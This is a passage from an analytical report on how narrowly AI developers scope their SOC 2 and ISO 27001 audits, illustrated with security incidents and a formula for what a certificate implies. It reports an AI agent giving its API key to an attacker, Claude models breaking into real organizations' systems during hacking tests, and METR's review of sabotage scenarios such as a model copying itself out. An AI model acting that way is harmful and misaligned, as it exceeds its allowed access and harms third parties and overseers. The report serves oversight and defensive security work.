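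Anthropic's pledge would therefore be the more promising one for this purpose if the evaluators are allowed to examine access as well as models. An earlier review suggests how much an outsider can learn from documents and interviews. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. The argument covered both internal and external use, and its nine scenarios included a model that copies itself out of the company and one that keeps running inside the company without permission.

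METR read unredacted reports, sent Anthropic written questions and interviewed key employees. It also had the company answer a checklist of assumptions, but wasn't able to publish the answers. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but disputed some of the reasoning. METR has relevant expertise and its review of the safety argument was serious, but it did not run the kind of test a Type 2 auditor does, such as picking 25 employees with access to an unreleased model and checking whether each one's access was approved.

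OpenAI also wants to make structured safety documentation a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk, as something the company is still working toward. A safety case could describe who can reach a model during training, which would give an outside reviewer a written claim to test, as management's system description does for an accountant. None of the programs described so far includes a promise that a reviewer will test employees' access in this way.

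### The case for a narrow scope

Cost is one respectable reason for developers to keep research out of the audits they show to customers. OpenAI wrote in August that securing its research environment took substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring alone used computing power equal to roughly a fifth of the amount being monitored. Those burdens come from the controls, which a company may need anyway. An audit would add interviews, samples and records, taking up time that researchers and security engineers could spend improving the controls.

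Secrecy is a stronger reason to leave a research cluster out of scope. A developer gives its SOC 2 report to many customers, some of whom may build competing models, and a list of the controls that failed on the cluster would also help a spy. METR accepted a similar argument from Anthropic. It said it could support the company's decision to withhold details of its training methods and the status of its internal research, because publishing them would plausibly have helped competitors.

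Research systems also change quickly. After the July incident, OpenAI reviewed its research workloads one by one. Some resumed under new controls, and others had to wait until engineers moved them to a more secure environment. A Type 2 report on the cluster for the year to June 2026 would have described a setup that the company began to replace within weeks. Auditors can cope with change, but customers would have paid indirectly for extensive testing of controls that no longer existed.

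The audits are also meant for customers, and a narrow report can be easier for them to use. A hospital that uses Tansy's API wants to know who can read its requests. If Tansy added the cluster to the same report, the hospital would have to read many pages about checkpoints and training jobs, and the auditor might qualify the opinion because of a failure on the cluster that had no effect on the hospital's data. Tansy may also have made its customers safer by separating the cluster from the API.

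These are good arguments against including a research cluster in a SOC 2 report for customers, but they are weaker against any outside examination. A developer could commission a separate examination and show the results only to its board, a regulator or a few assessors, which would solve most of the secrecy problem. The examination could cover only the storage that holds unreleased weights, the accounts that can open it and the central layer through which requests reach the models, without including every experiment. Those parts probably change less often than the research that depends on them, and OpenAI has already built several of them for its own purposes.

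## Test environments, experimental tools and business systems

AI developers also run many systems that belong to neither a product nor a research cluster. An engineer may build a prototype, a safety team may set up a fake company network for a model to attack, and the personnel department may subscribe to payroll software. Companies usually leave test systems outside a SOC 2 boundary and may leave out business software too. Intruders have used both kinds of system to reach what the companies wanted to protect.

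### Why companies leave these systems out

Suppose an engineer at Tansy builds a web page where colleagues can compare two versions of a model. It runs for nine days on one rented server. A Type 2 auditor samples from lists covering several months, such as the server inventory, and the page may not be on any of those lists. A quarterly access review could miss it too. Only the engineer knows how the page works, and may have forgotten by the time the auditor arrives. If Tansy required a second person to approve each edit, the experiment might not be worth doing.

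The page is designed to hold no customer data, so Tansy can leave it out without breaking a promise to customers. But it needs an API key to use a model. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to prove it may use the service. The engineer copies a key onto the server, where an intruder could find it, as with Fennel's database password on the laboratory computer. Teams can often test ordinary software with invented customers and a dummy database, but a prototype built around a powerful model isn't much use without the model. Even a throwaway tool at an AI developer may therefore hold a valuable credential.

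Test systems also accumulate permissions. An engineer testing whether a program can read the company calendar might give it broad rights for an afternoon and forget to remove them. Years later, the program may still have those rights even though nobody uses it.

### Microsoft's test account

Intruders got into the email of Microsoft's senior leaders through an old test system with rights of this kind (Microsoft, 2024). The US and UK governments identify the group, which Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, as Russia's foreign intelligence service.

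In late November 2023, the group began trying common passwords on a small number of accounts, slowly enough to avoid setting off alarms. One password worked on an account that didn't have multifactor authentication. The account belonged to an old, non-production test tenant (a tenant is an organization's separate area in Microsoft's cloud).

From there the group found an old test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. The application used OAuth, a standard that lets a program act with permissions someone has granted it. The group created more applications and a new user account to approve them, and used the old test application to give the new ones a role with access to corporate mailboxes. They took emails and attachments from senior leaders and from employees in cybersecurity, legal and other functions. At first they were looking for what Microsoft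 knew about them.

The security expert Schneier (2024), in *Microsoft Executives Hacked*, called this "nutty" and asked how a non-production test account could have access to executives' email. Microsoft's description of the attack suggests that the account didn't have direct access. The test application provided the connection, and it may not have had permission to open mailboxes itself, only to give other applications that permission. An auditor who asked for a list of every application that could read executives' email might therefore have missed it, unless they also asked which applications could grant such access.

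Microsoft detected the attack on January 12, 2024, and traced it through its email system's activity logs. According to ITPro's *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code and internal systems*, the company revealed after its first disclosure that the group had also got into source code repositories and internal systems. Microsoft found that the group had been targeting other organizations and began to notify them.

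Microsoft says its policy would require multifactor authentication if a team set up the same tenant today. It also advises customers to review the privileges of every account and application, especially those no longer in use. Microsoft had ISO 27001 certification for its cloud services at the time, but the public record doesn't show whether the test tenant was in the scope of any audit.

### The theft of METR's key

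METR's first incident of 2026 did less damage, but it is more relevant to who can use powerful models. METR (2026) published an unusually frank account of it.

In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal EC2 instance, a virtual server rented from Amazon. The researcher had deliberately made the server accessible from the public internet, behind a Google login. The app on the server was "vibe-coded", which usually means that an AI wrote most of the code from plain-language instructions. Because of a fail-open fault, the app let everyone in when the login check failed. Nothing alerted the researcher, and the server stayed open to the internet for several days.

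METR suspects that the attacker found the server by searching lists of recently registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. The attacker then asked one of the agents for its API key, and the agent provided it. The attacker also added a login credential to the server to get back in later. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used the stolen key to spend about $600,000 worth of credits on publicly available models. The models' developer had given METR the credits for free.

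METR gives several reasons why it took so long to notice:

- Its evaluations use models so heavily that large volumes of requests and strange error messages seemed normal.
- Its usage dashboard didn't show all users the requests that the developer had refused for exceeding a rate limit.
- It wasn't paying for the credits, so it had no natural ceiling on spending, and it had no way to set a limit on that key.

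Once METR realized that the extra usage didn't come from an evaluation, it traced the usage to the researcher's server. It stopped the server, revoked all of the researcher's access, replaced the credentials, wiped the researcher's laptop and told the AI developer. METR and its security consultant, Calif, found no compromise beyond the one key.

The attacker gained access only to public models, partly because the researcher had no access to anything more sensitive. METR keeps keys for public models separate from keys for unreleased models and models without their usual safeguards, and it deliberately places fewer restrictions on researchers who work only with public models. If the server had held one of the sensitive keys, the attacker might have used a non-public model for three weeks, although METR's stricter controls on those keys might have prevented a researcher from putting one there.

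METR doesn't say whether its SOC 2 report covered the server. It probably didn't, since METR had excluded developer sandboxes and non-production accounts, and a personal server with an experimental app closely resembles both. In response, METR expanded its rules on putting METR credentials or data on "non-METR infrastructure or devices", which suggests that the server may not even have been in one of METR's own cloud accounts.

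The SOC 2 examination couldn't have established that METR was safe from such a theft even if the server had been in scope. It was a Type 1 examination, so the auditor assessed the controls as of a single date, seven months before the theft, and didn't test whether they worked in practice.

A few weeks before the theft, METR had published a summary of its security measures, accurate as of February 17, 2026. METR wrote that these measures had contributed to its "SOC 2 Type I certification". Several were strong, but they protected METR's own computers and internal systems.

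| Measure that METR described in February | Likely effect on the theft in March |
|---|---|
| Staff sign in to a private network before they can reach internal infrastructure | None, because the server was on the public internet |
| Only approved applications can run on METR's computers | Probably none, because the app ran on a rented server |
| An internal proxy checks each request to a model | Probably none, because the attacker had the model provider's own key and could send requests without the proxy |
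| A central system collects logs from most platforms and looks for signs of an attack | Unclear, because METR doesn't specify whether it collected logs from the server |
| METR periodically reviews who has access | Little, because the reviews in its SOC 2 report were quarterly and the theft lasted three weeks |

Adding sandboxes to the audit boundary might not have helped much. An auditor generally starts from the company's own list of systems, and a researcher's personal server may not be on it. Keys are easier to control, because a company can track the ones it issued even if it doesn't know where employees copied them. After the incident, METR added spending alerts where it could, began to monitor for unusual use of keys, and shortened the life of its credentials. Those controls work wherever a researcher puts a key. An auditor could test them while examining the production platform and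 would also learn something about the sandboxes.

METR also set up a formal security review for researchers who want to put an application on the public internet. The review only works if researchers tell METR about their applications first.

### METR's public transcript viewer

In early May, METR learned from a tip that hackers were targeting it. They appeared to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. According to METR, they tried lists of stolen credentials, scanned newly launched services and tried to trick staff into giving up passwords. They used AI agents heavily to automate the search for weaknesses. METR turned off nearly all its public services and internal access to sensitive data while it worked out how far the attackers had got.

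One of the public services, an online viewer where METR publishes records of some of its tests, had a serious flaw. METR had accidentally exposed a function that let outsiders query the viewer's database. The function returned only public data by default, but a bug made it possible to get unpublished results too. The database was supposed to contain results only from models that weren't sensitive, but METR had mistakenly included some data from sensitive models.

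METR took the function offline during the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a bounty. The hackers had probed the function in passing, but METR found no indication that they had discovered the bug or obtained any nonpublic data.

It is less clear whether the public viewer was inside the audit boundary than whether the researcher's server was. METR's SOC 2 report covers a "web viewer" and the stores that hold test logs, but only authorized users on METR's private network could open the platform's web pages. The public viewer may have been a separate program that METR left out, or METR may have opened part of the platform to the public after the audit.

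METR doesn't say whether the viewer queried the platform's own data stores or a copy. If it queried the data stores themselves, METR had connected a public tool directly to an audited system. If it queried a copy, some sensitive transcripts may have ended up outside the audited stores, in a system with weaker protection. METR has since moved its public applications to a separate environment, so that a mistake in one of them can't expose internal data.

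### Test environments run by outside partners

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations during tests of the models' hacking skills. A company that excludes a test environment from scope may worry less about this kind of harm than about whether an intruder could use the environment to reach the company's own systems.

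An outside partner, Irregular, had provided the test environments. Anthropic asked the models to break into fictional targets and told them they had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In one test, Claude attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's production data. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in an environment built by Irregular.

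Anthropic says the tests ran on dedicated infrastructure that had no access to its sensitive internal systems or customers' data. That is a good reason to leave such an environment out of a product's SOC 2 report, because customers' data would be safe even if a test went wrong. But this isolation didn't protect the three organizations, which may not have been customers and may have had no service commitments from Anthropic. Criterion CC6.6 doesn't cover this kind of harm, because it concerns outside threats to the audited system. Here the test environment, which may have been outside the report's scope, was a threat to other organizations.

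Anthropic concluded that test environments, including those built by vendors, increasingly need to meet the same security standard as any other system in which its models run. It has since set requirements for partners to meet before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards. But a stricter rule for partners wouldn't prevent every incident of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorized actions online.

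People can also gain unauthorized access to models through partners' environments. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that members of an online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview without permission, reportedly with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's environment or affected its own systems. If the report is accurate, Anthropic's own systems could have passed a thorough audit while outsiders used the model through a contractor's account.

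### Business software

Business systems last longer than prototypes, and whole departments depend on them, but a company may leave them out of a SOC 2 report because they support the audited product only indirectly. METR's description, for instance, left it unclear whether Slack was in scope. Yet employees discuss unreleased models on Slack, and sales staff keep customer records.

In October 2026, a security startup called Cathedral said its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral was working under an Anthropic program that lets outsiders look for security flaws. The agents got in through outside companies' software for functions such as sales and human resources. Cathedral says the agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages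 about Anthropic's advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of its sales, HR and IT systems, but said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. In a statement quoted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), the company said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company had cut off access the same day. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed.

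If so, the incident partly supports Anthropic's way of dividing its systems, because the intruders reached the business software but not the model weights or customers' messages to Claude. However, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), the breached systems contained business contact details for some customers and partners, and basic user account records. A company that excluded its sales software because it believed the software held no customer data would need to check this.

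The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of not fully following the program's rules. Cathedral, which sells AI security tools and so benefits from the publicity, says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the Washington Post's request and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. According to 凤凰网, he said many companies struggle with the risks of connecting outside applications to their systems, but that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

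The public record doesn't show whether the business systems or the test environments were within the scope of Anthropic's SOC 2 report or ISO 27001 certificate. No one has publicly named the suppliers whose software Cathedral exploited. Those suppliers may well have their own SOC 2 reports, since business customers often ask for them. Such a report would cover the supplier's controls over its service, but not normally the permissions Anthropic gave the software when connecting it to other systems. An auditor would have to examine those permissions at Anthropic.

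## What a reader can infer from a certificate

Suppose an analyst at a nonprofit wants to know whether Tansy controls who can use its internal gateway, the service employees use to send requests to unreleased models. Tansy's website displays SOC 2 and ISO 27001 logos. How much the analyst can conclude about the gateway depends on what else Tansy will share.

### A logo or a web page

From the logos alone, the analyst can conclude only that Tansy claims an auditor has examined some part of the company, which may not include the gateway. The SOC 2 logo doesn't identify the system, the type of report or the period, and Tansy could display it even if the auditor had qualified the opinion. The ISO 27001 logo doesn't include the scope statement.

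A company can also keep displaying a certification logo while the audit behind it is in doubt. In March 2026, malware hit LiteLLM, an AI software project. TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026) reported that the project's website still displayed both certifications on March 25. LiteLLM had obtained them through Delve, the startup that denies fabricating audit evidence. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* announces a new report and says the project is recertifying with another vendor, Vanta. A visitor who saw only the logo couldn't tell which report it referred to. IANS Research warns that companies that relied on a flawed certification may face liability, so customers have reason to ask for more than a logo.

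A page that lists products is more useful, but the analyst has to check how the company defines "in scope". OpenAI counts a product as in scope "when it is covered by the controls assessed under that framework". Under that definition, a company could list a new product that shares audited controls, such as single sign-on, even if the auditor never examined the product itself.

The analyst should next ask Tansy for its ISO 27001 certificate and for a few facts about the SOC 2 report: its type, the system, categories and dates it covers, and whether the auditor qualified the opinion. The cover of METR's report shows all of these except whether the opinion was qualified, so a company could provide them without sending anything confidential.

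### The certificate or the SOC 3 report

The analyst can use the certificate's scope statement to judge whether the gateway is covered. Tansy's statement covers "the development, operation and support of the customer API", so the gateway is probably out of scope unless employees reach unreleased models through that API. If the statement covered "all research and internal IT", the gateway would probably be in scope.

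Even then, the analyst could conclude only that Tansy had to consider the risks to the gateway and that an auditor could have asked about them, not that Tansy restricts or records requests to unreleased models.

The analyst should also check the expiry date, look up the certificate in the certification body's directory, and note the version of the statement of applicability. They should read limiting words such as "production" or "supporting" as carefully as product names.

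A SOC 3 report is stronger evidence about the system it names, because an accountant has given an opinion on that system's controls. It may also list the teams involved, as OpenAI's did for 2022. But it leaves out the list of tests, so the analyst can't see whether anyone examined the gateway's user accounts.

The analyst should next ask Tansy whether the gateway is inside the boundary of the ISMS, the SOC 2 system description, both or neither, and request the paragraph that defines each boundary. Tansy might be willing to quote those paragraphs even if it won't release the full documents.

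### The full SOC 2 report and the statement of applicability

A reader with the full SOC 2 report can try to trace a particular system to a particular test. For the gateway, the analyst would:

1. Read the auditor's opinion, and note any qualification, the type of report and the dates.
2. Look for the gateway under any name. METR's appears as the "Middleman model-proxy service", so a search for "gateway" would miss it.
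3. Read the exclusions and the general rule for the boundary.
4. Find the controls on granting, reviewing and removing access, and on logging.
5. In a Type 2 report, check whether the auditor tested those controls on the gateway's own accounts and logs.
6. Read any exceptions, which are cases in which a control failed a test, and the company's response to them.

The fifth step is the hardest, because a report may describe a test without naming the systems the auditor sampled from. All 25 accounts in a sample might come from Tansy's single sign-on system, and none from the gateway's list of people who can select unreleased models.

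KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) advises readers to check how the auditor tested each control and, if the auditor mostly questioned staff, to ask how that showed the control worked. KPMG also warns against a "test of one". For example, an auditor who inspects a single security alert learns that the alert system is in use, but not whether staff consistently dealt with alerts during the period. KPMG sells SOC 2 examinations and has an interest in making cheaper ones look weak, but readers can easily apply this advice to any report, including KPMG's own.

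The usefulness of a logging control also depends on what it records. METR's monitoring tool, Datadog, records the source and destination addresses, the username and the time. From these, METR could tell who connected to a system and when, but not what that person asked a model to do. The platform's separate audit log may record the requests, but the description doesn't list its contents.

The analyst can use the statement of applicability to check whether Tansy has implemented the Annex A controls on access rights, logging and monitoring, but only if the gateway is inside the ISMS. A reader can't combine an ISO 27001 control over one system with a SOC 2 test of another.

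At best, the analyst would find that the auditor had sampled from the gateway's full user list, found an approval for each person in the sample, and confirmed that the logs had no gaps. The analyst could then reasonably conclude that access control at the gateway probably worked during the audit period, but still wouldn't know whether anyone reads the logs or whether an employee with proper approval has misused a model. The remaining questions for Tansy would be what has changed since the period ended and whether employees have other ways to run the same models.

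### When a document doesn't mention a system

Most readers will find that their document doesn't mention the system they care about. The company may have excluded the system, or included it without naming it, since a description can't list every server and internal tool. General wording may also cover it, as "research" on IBM's certificate may cover a particular laboratory.

The more detailed the document, the more a reader can infer from an omission. If Tansy's system description named 40 internal services, including the tool that books meeting rooms, but left out the gateway, the analyst could reasonably suspect a deliberate exclusion. The analyst could infer very little from the same omission in a one-sentence scope statement about "AI services". An explicit exclusion, like METR's of developer sandboxes, is better for the reader than either because the reader doesn't have to guess.

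A statement that nothing went wrong may not apply to excluded systems. METR's report states that no significant incidents had occurred "to the services provided to user entities" since August 1, 2025. Sandboxes are outside the report's boundary, so a reader shouldn't assume that this statement covers them.

Some companies don't mention their audits. *Cyber risk and voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) audits* (Schoenfeld, 2024) uses hand-collected data on the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. About 29% of them had SOC audits, as did about 62% of the information technology firms. The vast majority of firms in the sample didn't list their SOC audit status online. The lack of an audit logo on a company's website is therefore weak evidence that it has no audit, at least for large listed companies. AI developers that sell to businesses have more reason to advertise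 an audit.

### The chance that a control works

The analyst can use a simple formula to combine these judgments. For a control on system X, after a clean report:

chance that the control works = s·q + (1 − s)·b

Here *s* is the chance that X was in scope, *q* is the chance that the control works if the auditor examined X, and *b* is the chance that it works if the auditor didn't. The first term covers the case where X was in scope, and the second covers the case where it wasn't.

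Suppose the analyst sets *q* at 0.9 and *b* at 0.5. If the scope statement suggests that the gateway is almost certainly excluded, *s* might be 0.1, and the result is 0.09 + 0.45 = 0.54. If the gateway is almost certainly included, *s* might be 0.9, and the result is 0.81 + 0.05 = 0.86. Without any report, the analyst would have put the chance at 0.5, so the same clean report adds 4 percentage points in the first case and 36 in the second.

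These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured *q* or *b* for AI developers. The table gives results for other assumptions.

| Assumption | X probably excluded (*s* = 0.1) | X probably included (*s* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case (*q* = 0.9, *b* = 0.5) | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Shared controls also protect X (*b* = 0.6) | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| The company leaves out its weakest systems (*b* = 0.3) | 0.36 | 0.84 |
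| The audit was careless (*q* = 0.6) | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The value of *s* comes from the scope documents. It is often the easiest of the three to improve, because the company knows the answer and can give it in a sentence. If Tansy confirmed that the gateway was in scope, the result in the basic case would rise from 0.54 to 0.9. A perfect auditor, with *q* at 1, would raise it only to 0.55.

*q* should be below 1 even for a careful auditor, partly because auditors work from samples. If one in 50 of the gateway's accounts lacked an approval, a random sample of 25 would miss all of them about 60% of the time. *q* should be lower for a Type 1 report, or for one whose audit period ended long ago. Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA is concerned about firms that use identical tests for different clients, which is another reason for caution about an unfamiliar auditor. If X was in scope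 but the auditor tested the control only on other systems, *q* should be closer to *b*.

The value of *b* is the hardest to choose. It should be above zero, because companies protect many systems that no auditor examines. It should also be an estimate for the systems the company left out, which may differ from its other systems. For example, *b* should be low if Tansy excluded the gateway because its access rules were a mess, but it could be higher than for the audited API if Tansy wanted to keep the details of its strictest defenses from customers.

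Shared controls are a reason to raise *b*, and some evidence suggests that audits improve security beyond the systems auditors examine. Liu (2025), in *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches*, studied the clients of auditors who had improved their testing of IT controls, in some cases after inspectors from their US regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, found fault with it. These clients became significantly less likely to suffer a data breach. Financial auditors test only the systems that matter for a company's accounts, but an earlier version of the paper (Liu, 2023) notes that companies' data and control systems are increasingly integrated, so a better audit of one may improve others. The study covered financial audits of listed companies, and the benefit would probably be smaller for a research cluster that a developer had deliberately isolated from its other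 systems.

The formula also applies to only one control at a time. The chance that access approvals and request logs both work is lower. In the basic case with *s* at 0.1, it is about 0.31, if the two controls work or fail independently once it is known whether the gateway was in scope.

### Whether certified companies have fewer breaches

Data on breaches could replace some of these guesses, but researchers have published little that would help. Boritz and colleagues described security incidents at companies with SOC 2 reports, and their causes, as subjects still open for research. Schoenfeld studied which companies buy SOC audits and what they pay, but not whether they have fewer breaches.

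Schoenfeld's findings suggest that a SOC audit at a large company can involve substantial work. The audits were associated with about $900,000 a year in extra audit-related fees, which Schoenfeld translates into roughly 3,000 hours at $300 an hour. The auditor of Amazon Web Services evaluated 92 controls. These figures are a reason to set *q* fairly high for such a company, although a startup's audit may be far smaller.

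For ISO 27001, the most direct figures come from Mirtsch, who asked 180 German organizations whether they had ever had an incident that affected the confidentiality, integrity or availability of important information. Mirtsch writes that organizations that had adopted the standard had fewer breaches, but the survey figures suggest the opposite. The figures for the other organizations come from subtracting the adopters from the full sample.

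| | Had an incident | Had none | Didn't know | No answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters of ISO 27001 | 16 (30%) | 18 (34%) | 8 (15%) | 11 (21%) | 53 |
| Other organizations | 28 (22%) | 72 (57%) | 19 (15%) | 8 (6%) | 127 |

These numbers are too small, and too many answers are missing, to show whether ISO 27001 makes companies more or less secure. Adopters were also more often very large, so they may have attracted more attacks, and a company with better monitoring notices more of them. Some incidents may have happened before the company adopted the standard. The adopters themselves believed the standard had reduced their risk of breaches. On a scale from 1 to 5, certified organizations rated their agreement with that statement at 3.8 on average, and uncertified adopters at 4.1.

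Özmen and colleagues repeat the mistaken claim in their review of earlier research. They report the lower number of breaches as a finding about certified organizations, although only 20 of the 53 adopters had a certificate. The other studies they review mostly concern money. Two, covering 32 and 25 companies, found that certification didn't benefit share prices. A study of 111 announcements found a positive share price reaction, and a study of 143 listed US firms found better profitability and productivity. A rise in share price may reflect investors' expectation of fewer breaches, but it isn't evidence that certified companies have fewer.

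A thesis by Pandey compares certified and uncertified organizations across 40 major breaches from 2014–2015 and 2019–2024. A sample of breaches can help identify which controls failed, and Pandey highlights access control, operations security and supplier relations. The sample can't show whether certified companies have fewer breaches, because that would require data on companies that had none.

Some relevant evidence comes from a different kind of audit. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires listed US companies to report on their internal controls over financial reporting. Westland (2018), in *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches*, estimated that a negative assessment under section 404 of the act was associated with about 8.5% more breaches. Negative assessments accompanied all of the credit card breaches in the data but only about a third of the insider breaches.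 Westland suggests that employees were using portable devices to get around strict controls. A clean opinion may therefore be less reassuring about the risk of an employee copying a model than about the risk of an outsider stealing it.

The evidence is clearer for specific precautions than for certificates. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Cybersecurity Precautions* (2022) analyzed a survey of 993 firms, 46% of which had suffered an incident in the previous twelve months. Among large firms outside high-risk industries and without a significant internet presence, four basic precautions cut the estimated probability of an incident from 69% to 21%. The firms reported their own incidents, and those with poor security may have missed some, so the true effect could be larger. A customer may learn more by asking whether a company has specific controls on a specific system than whether it has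 a certificate.

None of these results separates narrow scopes from broad ones, so they could hide a real benefit. Suppose certification halves the breaches in the systems it covers, but only a fifth of a typical company's breaches happen in those systems. Total breaches would fall by 10%, and a survey of 53 adopters would almost certainly be too small to detect the difference. A better study would record which system the intruders entered and check whether the scope statement in force at the time covered it. Certification bodies' directories would supply many of the scope statements, but companies rarely publish enough about a breach to identify the system.

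### Questions to ask an AI developer

A developer may have good reason not to describe its defenses in detail, but it can answer most of the following questions without helping a thief. Several need only a yes or no.

1. **Are the computers that store your unreleased model weights inside the boundary of your SOC 2 report or your ISMS?** If only some of them are, ask which, and ask for the sentence in the scope document that includes them.
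2. **Who can open those weights or start a job on the research cluster, and who approves that access?** An outside auditor should have checked a sample of the approvals. A policy that requires approval is weaker evidence.
3. **Through which internal endpoints can employees and AI agents use unreleased models, and which endpoints did the auditor examine?** The answer should cover customer products, separate gateways and models that staff run directly on the cluster.
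4. **Do your access reviews cover service accounts and API keys as well as people?** The thief who used METR's key for three weeks didn't need an employee's login.
5. **Do you log every request to an unreleased model, and who reads the logs?** Ask how long the company keeps them, whether the people they record can delete them, and whether the auditor tested them over a period or only confirmed that logging was switched on.
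6. **Which systems did you exclude from the last audit, and why?** Research, test environments, contractors' systems and business software each deserve a separate answer.
7. **Which excluded systems can connect to included ones, and which company-wide controls apply to both?** This helps a reader choose a value for *b*.
8. **What has entered or left the scope since the last audit, and on what date?** Ask also about incidents in excluded systems, which the company may not have had to report to its auditor or customers.
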